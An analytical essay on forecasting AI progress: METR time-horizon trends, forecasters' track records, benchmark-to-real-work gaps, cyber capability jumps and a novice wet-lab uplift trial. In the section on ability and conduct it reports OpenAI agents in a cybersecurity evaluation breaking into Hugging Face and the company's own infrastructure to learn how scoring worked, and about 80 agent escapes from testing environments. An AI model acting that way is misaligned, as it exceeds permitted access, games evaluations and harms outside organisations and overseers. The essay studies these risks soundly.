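Farmer and Lafond's formula can roughly estimate the full range, on the bold assumption that AI time horizons behave like costs. A seven-month doubling time is a yearly improvement of about 1.19 in natural logarithms. The relation between speed and K across the 53 technologies would put K at about 0.92. With six years of data and a forecast 1.67 years ahead, the typical error is then a factor of about 3.9. In March 2025, this calculation would have given a projection of 7 hours, with a range of roughly 2 to 28 hours. The actual result, 27 hours, only just fits. This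 K is probably too high, since METR's early points lay closer to a straight line than it implies, and 1.19 is also faster than any rate in Farmer and Lafond's data. But a forecast of "about seven hours" with no range would have been much further from the truth than one with this range.

### How forecasters did

People who follow AI closely can adjust a trend by judgement, and several made predictions specific enough to check.

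In late 2025, a researcher informally asked METR staff what the 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The best published result at the time was 2 hours and 42 minutes. The dozen or so who answered gave, on average, a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, which implies a median of roughly 22 hours. That was a bold forecast, because it required about three doublings in little more than a year. November's 27 hours falls between the two levels. The staff also gave about a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report, which was reasonable given the new tasks.

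Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reached a similar answer in January 2026. According to Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence, the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. The forecast gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

A few weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote that the January forecast already felt "much too conservative". METR's task set had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone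 could measure it.

With less than a month of the year left, the January forecast looks much better than the revision. At the November pace, going from 27 hours to 100 would take nearly seven months. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra's guess concerned tasks like those in the old set and the 27-hour figure comes from harder ones. Even so, the revision relied heavily on one new estimate with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval included the six or seven hours that the January trend implied for a model released when Opus 4.6 was.

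Cotra also doubted that the unit would keep its meaning. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but a month-long project is often a collection of shorter ones. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and hand work to each other, they may be able to make progress on projects of almost any length, and the measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra expected this to work only partly, since dividing up a large project well is itself a long task. Error formulas therefore leave out some of the uncertainty in a projection of several hundred hours.

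The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier questions) and 3 among the public. Claude Mythos reached that level in late May, about three weeks after the forecasts were published, according to a gentic.news article citing a social media post. This is weak evidence for an exact date, but if it is even roughly right, all three groups greatly underestimated the pace of progress, although their answers may have been some weeks old when published.

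These groups also disagreed much more about later years than about 2026. Their forecasts of the task length a system would manage at the end of 2026 were only half an hour apart. But when asked when a system would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster chose 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Their agreement about the near future was therefore a poor guide to whether they agreed on how fast task length would grow.

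### Whether the errors ran one way

If forecasters always underestimated AI, anyone planning a precaution could simply move every date forward. The record is more mixed than that.

In 2025, AI progressed more slowly than several bold forecasts had predicted. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably strong arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August of that year. GPT-5, released that month, had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of the year. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), readers pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. They added that the scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing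 real software, by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

In 2026 the errors mostly went the other way. The 80% forecasts above were too low. *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would soon slow to a doubling every seven months, and so far that has been too low as well. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, whereas METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Zvi adds that this put research several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, which had looked too fast the previous summer.

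Greenblatt therefore erred in opposite directions in successive years, and Cotra went from a good forecast to one that now looks too high. Both may have given too much weight to the latest surprise. A modest speed-up seemed reasonable after a year without big jumps, and one startling result in February then made 100 hours seem reasonable too. This is only a guess from two people's records, but the hindcasts on costs also support looking further back, since Farmer and Lafond got better forecasts by averaging over more years.

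Remembered forecasts are also a biased sample, because people talk most about the ones that were strikingly right or wrong. Surveys with fixed questions are better evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey that asked many people the same questions about 2025. Even within this survey, the direction of the error depended on the question. Scores on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, rose faster than the combined forecast, while public interest in AI rose more slowly. One participant, Jonas, did worst on SWE-bench Verified, by overestimating progress, and two others, Daniel and Thomas, also overestimated progress on RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research.

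The direction of the error may also depend on whether the projection is about a benchmark or real work. Naam reports that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's chart or *AI 2027* would suggest. On that evidence, someone could underestimate the next benchmark score and still overestimate what it means for actual research.

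### Errors in the date

A precaution usually needs a date more than a value. An error in the level converts into an error in the date:

error in date = d × log₂(f)

Here d is the doubling or halving time and f is the factor by which the forecast missed. The same f can cause very different delays, depending on d. The price of column-made DNA has halved about every nine years, so a twofold error in the price shifts the projected date by about nine years. For AI time horizons, a twofold error shifts the date by 3.6 months if they double every 3.6 months.

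The sequencing forecast had the cost halving about every ten months, and its figure for May 2022 was too low by a factor of about 100. It had the cost reaching its actual May 2022 level in late 2016, five and a half years too early. A safeguard timed to that forecast would have been ready long before anyone needed it.

The seven-month AI projection erred in the more dangerous direction, by giving too late a date. It would have put a 27-hour horizon at the end of 2027, about 13 months after METR reported one. Suppose a government had decided in March 2025 to have a safeguard ready by the time AI reached that level, and the safeguard took a year to prepare. Officials relying on the projected date would have begun in December 2026, when public models had already reached that level.

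Cotra's January range is easier to convert into time. Going from 15 hours to 40 takes about 1.4 doublings, or five months at the November pace and nine at METR's long-run rate of 196 days per doubling. Cotra gave that range only a 60% chance of containing the answer, so a planner who wanted to be late no more than one time in ten would have to allow for an earlier date than its 40-hour end implies.

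## Testing whether higher AI scores bring harm closer

Even a perfect projection of the AI time horizon would predict only when systems will reach a given test score. Predicting when they will cause harm also requires evidence that systems with higher scores do better at real work, that this improvement brings a dangerous ability, and that a system with that ability will do damage, either on its own or when someone uses it. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. There is now quite good evidence about performance at real work, but much less about whether systems will do damage.

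### From test scores to real work

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how AI performs in its own research. The company estimates how often coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, finish tasks from its staff without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Benchmark scores also rose over those months.

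The figures behind the average vary widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work, August to October 2026 | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
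| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

With differences this large, the average success rate can change just because people delegate different tasks. Suppose agents did only monitoring and user-facing code, at the rates in the table. If monitoring grew from 10% of their tasks to 40%, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself warns of this. But an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would instead hide some of the agents' improvement.

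For that September report, an AI classifier judged whether each agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out unclear cases. OpenAI has since updated this method. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that the pretraining researchers behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credit people with every idea they considered central. Some of them described working out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in conversation with an agent.

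### Naam's case against the charts

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such data refute the charts behind forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Naam estimates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after raising it to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes from Google's. The horizons people infer from capability scores are roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

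The two sides of this comparison use different measures of task length. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam concedes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume someone who already knows the code, a nine-hour task on METR's scale could be a one-hour task on theirs. Dividing the gaps by the full factor of ten would reduce them to about three and four.

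Success also means different things, because METR's tasks have fixed instructions and usually a result that a program can check, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or impossible. Naam's adjustment accounts for some of this difference, but nobody outside the companies can say whether it is the right size. The mix of tasks also differs, because METR picks tasks that suit a test, while researchers pick whatever they want done that day.

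I doubt these mismatches explain everything, and Naam is probably right about the level. An 80% horizon of several hours on a benchmark doesn't mean that a company can give an AI several hours of work and get it back finished four times in five. But a gap in level only delays when AI reaches a given horizon on real work. If both measures doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months, and a 3.3-fold gap about six months.

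Naam's stronger claim, that the gap is widening, is about growth rates. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The table shows the results of fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the two bands of tasks, treating tasks in one band as 2.8 hours long and those in the other as 5.7 hours long.

| Horizon inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
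| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These numbers are uncertain. A curve with two parameters can fit any two points exactly, so the fit doesn't show that the curve is right, and the 80% figures are for tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment. Still, the numbers suggest that both sides are partly right. AI's performance on real work improved only somewhat more slowly than on METR's chart when measured at 50% success, but it hardly improved at 80%.

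Agents apparently got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. One possible reason is that some requests fail whatever their length. If a tenth of all requests were too vague for anyone to complete, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would then stay short even as its abilities grew. Naam's data are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI can replace researchers on the schedule the charts imply, but a weaker reason to think that growth in the underlying ability has slowed.

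Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of changing delegation. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. So the newer model helped people do more, at least on a narrow task whose result a computer can measure.

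### Work that needs judgment

METR has begun to test AI models on work that no program can score. In one task, models design new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers grade the designs. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". It also reports that METR staff found none of the designs useful, which fits poorly with the grades. The grades are more informative here because they show a change over time. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

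Kinniment and colleagues found that, on coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish, so the absence of an exponential curve for judgment partly reflects a lack of measurements.

In an October study, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, its own workspace and a single attempt, with no human help. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

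Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead on the eleven tasks, although GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on Epoch AI's capability index. Eleven tasks are probably too few to reveal a difference that small. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks, and no model reliably met Epoch's standard for its own work.

That verdict doesn't show how close the models came. The number of tasks on which models meet a strict standard can stay near zero while they get steadily closer to that standard, and then rise very quickly. When the task is dangerous, this pattern makes it much harder to time a precaution.

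### From general skill to a dangerous ability

Suppose a harmful operation has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. An AI system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole operation about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Steady gains in per-step accuracy therefore produce an abrupt rise in the overall success rate. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the system can't repair its mistakes. A system that notices an error and tries again would reach the same success rates at lower per-step accuracy.

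The success rate that matters also depends on who is using the AI. An employer wants most attempts to work, so Naam's 80% is a sensible standard for replacing staff, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%. A forecast based on when the 50% horizon reaches the length of the operation would then give far too late a date. If a failed attempt alerts the victim or uses up something the attacker can't replace, reliability matters more and the same forecast may be too early.

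What developers train for also matters. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Breaking into computers depends heavily on finding faults in code, so I expect that ability to arrive earlier than a trend averaged over all kinds of work would suggest. An ability that depends on judgment or manual skill could lag well behind that trend, so biological misuse needs separate evidence.

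AI scores in cybersecurity rose abruptly between March and April 2026. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capability index, Mantell and Stewart give OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, a score of 157. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 165. By October the leading models had reached 171. The top score therefore rose eight points in about a month, then six points in about six months. At the later pace, the eight-point rise would have taken about eight months.

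Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and equal increases on the index may not reflect equal increases in ability. But the pace changed enough that someone planning in March for a safeguard against AI-assisted hacking would have been unwise to assume a smooth trend.

A dangerous ability also tends to appear first in restricted models and later in open-weight ones. A developer can restrict a model that runs only on its own computers, but can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, about the same as the leading restricted models six or seven months earlier. Defenders can use that interval to fix faults, starting as soon as the first restricted model shows that AI can find them, but many precautions take longer than that to put in place.

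OpenAI's experience with its Astra model suggests that companies sometimes discover an ability by testing a model that already exists. OpenAI says it moved Astra to more secure computers on 7 August because of preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a danger level in the company's own safety rules. It doesn't say whether any trend had predicted that date. Either way, direct tests triggered the precaution, and a company that tests often doesn't need its forecasts to be as accurate.

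### From ability to conduct

A capability score measures what a system achieves when asked to do its best. Its behavior in ordinary use depends on what its training rewarded, what its instructions permit, what it has access to and who is watching, and the score measures none of these. A more capable system can do more damage if it misbehaves and may find more ways around a restriction, but it may also understand better what people want. The score doesn't show which effect is larger.

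Until recently, arguments about harmful conduct by AI agents relied mostly on thought experiments and artificial tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose platform developers use to share AI models. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

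On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

AI agents working together have therefore now broken into an outside organisation without permission, though not at the scale people fear most. In 2022, Carlsmith listed hacking as an illustration of how AI might gain power. In this case, all three links held: the agents had the skill to attack a real target, they used it there, and the isolation that should have stopped them failed.

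The incident is much weaker evidence about larger harms. The agents were already working on a hacking test, so an attack was similar to their assigned work. It would be a greater departure for an agent handling invoices. The agents' attack seems to have been aimed at getting information about a score, not at money, control of computers or their own survival. OpenAI could still shut down its service and change the conditions. For such behavior to become a catastrophe, agents would have to pursue a goal that brought them into lasting conflict with people, and continue after people had noticed.

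The narrow motive is only partly reassuring, though. Carlsmith worried that AI systems would seek power because it is useful for many other goals, not for its own sake. Breaking into a company to find out how a test works is a small example of getting through somebody else's defences for an ordinary goal. One incident can't establish whether agents would take larger steps for goals that mattered more to them.

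Some well-informed people nevertheless expect very large harms soon. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government. The magazine says forecasts of disaster that soon are unusual even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom are thinking of a few years. It says the most influential new evidence is METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. That finding helps forecast AI's capabilities, but the incidents are the only evidence of what AI will do with them.

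Counting incidents is harder than it looks. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 cases in which agents escaped their testing environments, as EconoTimes reports. Without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran, and for how long, nobody can turn 80 cases into a rate. More agents also mean more chances for something to go wrong:

expected incidents = incidents per agent-day × number of agent-days

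According to Infobae, the average OpenAI researcher went from using about half a working day of agent time per calendar day in May to 5.7 working days in October, an 11-fold rise. If OpenAI had cut incidents per agent-day by 80% over those months, the number of incidents per researcher would still have more than doubled. Incidents can therefore become more frequent even as agents behave better. The increase is still a reason for precautions, because the harm to victims of break-ins depends on the total number of incidents.

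## Testing whether cheaper biotechnology and better AI advice bring harm closer

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could carry out the entire attack through a computer, but a biological attack still requires someone to handle living material in a laboratory. Higher AI scores on biology tests therefore aren't yet evidence that more people could carry out such an attack.

### What an attack needs

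To carry out a deliberate biological attack, someone generally has to want to cause mass harm, know what to make, obtain the materials and equipment, have the practical skill to make it, and release it so that it spreads disease. The measured trends bear on some of these five conditions much more than others.

| Condition | Trends that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Intent | None |
| Knowledge | AI scores on biology tests, which have risen fast |
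| Materials and equipment | DNA prices, although sellers' checks and the law also matter |
| Practical skill | No trend yet, only a few trials with novices |
| Release | None, although AI may help with planning |

Olvera writes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps mainly with early research and planning. Most of the later steps are physical, and if each of seven steps had a 50% chance of success, all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time. Olvera concludes that even with help on some steps, the odds of success would remain extremely low.

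Olvera's calculation correctly gives a low chance of completing all seven steps, but it understates how much AI could raise that chance. If AI raised two of the steps from 50% to 90%, the overall chance would roughly triple, from 0.8% to a still low 2.5%. The calculation also allows only one try at each step. With three independent tries at every step, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven would be about 39%, though some steps can't be repeated.

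### Access or skill

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes how the barriers to bioterrorism have fallen. Cheap sequencing has put the genomes of dangerous organisms in public databases, laboratory kits cost a few hundred dollars online, and AI models can now explain specialist literature to anyone. If expense and obscurity used to limit how many people were capable of an attack, removing them would allow more people with bad intentions to act, even if such people remain a tiny share of the population.

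Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study the history of biological weapons programmes, reply that price and information were never the main obstacles. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel examined the 2002 poliovirus synthesis, which had alarmed people because the scientists started from a published sequence and DNA they had ordered. She found that the work depended on craft skills the laboratory had built up over years, which its published method didn't convey. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several state programmes with Aum Shinrikyo and argued that organisation mattered too. A programme has to keep experienced people together and let them share what they learn, and secrecy makes both difficult. Soviet scientists took years to reproduce one plant's anthrax work at another, even with the documents and some of the original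 staff.

If they are right, DNA could become free and AI could answer every written question without greatly changing who could mount an attack. Scholars call this unwritten skill tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. Even moving small amounts of liquid with a pipette can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right.

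Scientists at the nonprofit SecureBio think this argument treats very different skills as one. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a whole procedure in order in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They agree that diagnosing such failures is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so many people have those skills.

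Nearly all of those graduates learned with teachers and working equipment, which somebody acting in secret would lack. The claim about the simplest route matters more, but it is hard to settle in public because the evidence for it would be close to a set of instructions. It is more practical to give beginners a harmless version of the work and see how far they get.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial in the summer of 2025 to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a tool than a similar group does without it. Vogel sat on the advisory board.

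The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and four hours on how to use AI, which everyone received before the random assignment. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no written procedures, and had them choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety filters off. The people scoring the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

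Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each of three core tasks that together modelled the making of a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. The virus used can't reproduce by itself and is simpler to make than influenza.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
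| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either, although the one for keeping cells alive came close (P = 0.059).

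There were some signs that AI helped people along the way. The AI group succeeded with the cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their statistical model gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The result across 21 steps is weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be, because the same people move from one step to the next, and a group that leads early in a task will probably still lead later.

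The table supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Most beginners learned to pipette accurately and keep cells alive without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected keeping cells alive to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. This fits Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. But more than 80% of both groups failed to assemble the DNA or produce the virus, and more than 90% failed to complete the whole sequence.

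### What four completions against five can rule out

So few people finished that two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, with 7.8% against 6.6%. The other group's five completions among 76 people are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Even if AI doubled the true rate from 4% to 8%, five completions without it and four with it wouldn't be surprising.

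Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculate that at those rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI made no difference.

The trial does rule out very large effects. If AI had raised the true success rate to 27%, the chance of four or fewer completions among 77 people would be about one in a million.

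To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and on the three core tasks by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The cruder comparison of four completions with five gives a ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62; the repeated upper limit is a coincidence). On any of these estimates, AI could have doubled novices' success but is unlikely to have multiplied it by five.

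The upper bound of 2.62 applies to one task, and gains on several tasks can compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of succeeding at all three by about 2.7. A real attempt would involve more steps than the trial did, so a modest gain at each step could produce a larger gain overall, although the chance of completing every step without AI would be much lower.

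The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attempt by somebody acting alone, and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a single project. But participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anybody for help, and they had only 156 hours, far less than a determined person could spend.

### The virology benchmark

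Before the trial, the most alarming evidence came from the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 beat 94% of the experts. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work, which is supposed to require knowledge that people learn through practice and rarely write down.

SecureBio gave three dozen leading virologists portions of the test matched to their specialities, and they averaged 22%, so a model can outscore most experts without answering most questions correctly. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

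The computer-based study by Scale AI and SecureBio included this virology test among its eight sets of tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Zhang and colleagues estimated that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score alone. Part of that gap may exist because the novices used older models, but they evidently also missed much of what the models could offer.

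Even the low end of that interval, 2.63, is slightly above the high end of the trial's estimate for a typical laboratory task. The two estimates measure different things, accuracy on questions and completed physical work, but the contrast is large enough to show that a gain on a computer can be much smaller in the laboratory.

Benchmarks also make the task easier for the model, because an expert writes the question in the right terms and includes the relevant facts. A beginner with a cloudy flask may not know which facts are relevant. *LABBench2* (2026), a benchmark for biology research, shows how much such help matters. It made kinds of task from an earlier benchmark more realistic, for instance by asking for open answers instead of multiple choice and by making models find or read the material themselves. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model.

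### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Some people took the trial as proof that the need for tacit knowledge protects us, while others thought that mid-2025 models weren't good enough. These readings lead to different forecasts, because better models would remove bad advice but would help much less with poor manual skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on assembling DNA, the one task on which the AI group did worse. Participants first had to work out which pieces to join and by what method. This step needs only a computer, so AI should have been good at it.

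The trial's original records pointed to poor laboratory skills in the AI group. Of the 60 people in that group who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, and only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested the wrong pieces, and then used those. According to the notebooks, 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of them also used a suitable method. The 12 successes therefore came from 29 people with a workable plan, a success rate of up to 41% for the hands-on work.

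So bad advice explains part of the trial's result. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. If the number completing all three core tasks had also doubled, the AI group's completion rate would have been roughly 11%. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose badly may also have been worse at lab work. A lack of tacit knowledge could still explain much of the result, because at least 59% of those with a workable plan failed at just this one of the three tasks.

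Participants' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if part of the difficulty was seeing how to do a procedure. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. But people who used AI more did no better with the cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

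### Results with 2026 models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That inference is reasonable, but they tested the models' advice rather than people following it. As of early November 2026, they still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

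Other evidence also suggests that a result from mid-2025 is out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. Of these findings, 44% no longer held and another 34% had weakened considerably. Those that no longer held were mostly failures of ability, such as inventing references or losing facts in the middle of a long document. Recommending the wrong DNA is a failure of this kind. But the trial's result also reflects novices' lack of manual skill, so it probably won't become as outdated as a finding about a model alone.

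*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites work in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering poliovirus from synthetic DNA. It also reports that AI agents did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. These results suggest that bad advice is already becoming less of an obstacle, but no randomised trial of comparable size has yet shown how much further a beginner gets with good advice.

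### Trained people

Some critics think the trial tested the wrong people. A novice can't easily tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one, whereas a biologist stuck at one point in a project may need only one good answer. The September review suggests that even basic university training could increase the benefit of using AI, because trained users ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. If so, trained people will get dangerous help from AI before beginners do, and a trial with beginners will detect the danger late.

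Two past cases lend this objection some support. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme included members with scientific training. The counter-argument is that untrained people far outnumber trained ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has one million people with relevant training and 300 million without, and that one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. There would be one trained attacker and 300 untrained ones. If the trained attacker has a 3% chance of success and each untrained one has a 0.01% chance, each group has 0.03 expected successes. If AI then doubles the trained attacker's chance and multiplies each untrained attacker's by 1.4, the trained group adds 0.03 expected successes and the untrained group adds 0.012. But if each untrained attacker started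 with a 0.1% chance, the untrained group would add 0.12, more than the trained group. Nobody knows these probabilities, so it isn't safe to ignore either group.

The Active Site trial can't settle the matter. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped participants work with the cells, but everyone in the trial was close to a beginner. Luca Righetti of METR, a co-author of the trial, thinks studies of experts are feasible but will be much harder. Experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the research would need closer oversight. For now, the best laboratory evidence is about near-beginners, who may need the most help.

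### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12% completion rate without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, but the comparison is noisy because there were only 17 of them.

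The forecasters therefore overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them. This is a reason for caution when reading benchmark results, because models were already beating most experts on written tests, and most well-informed people expected this to carry over to the laboratory far more than it did.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely humans were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3% before the forecasters saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. By then they had also seen each other's forecasts, which may explain some of the change.

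The forecasters then estimated the outbreak risk under several hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026. Their median estimate was 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did while the internet group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half of the AI group did.

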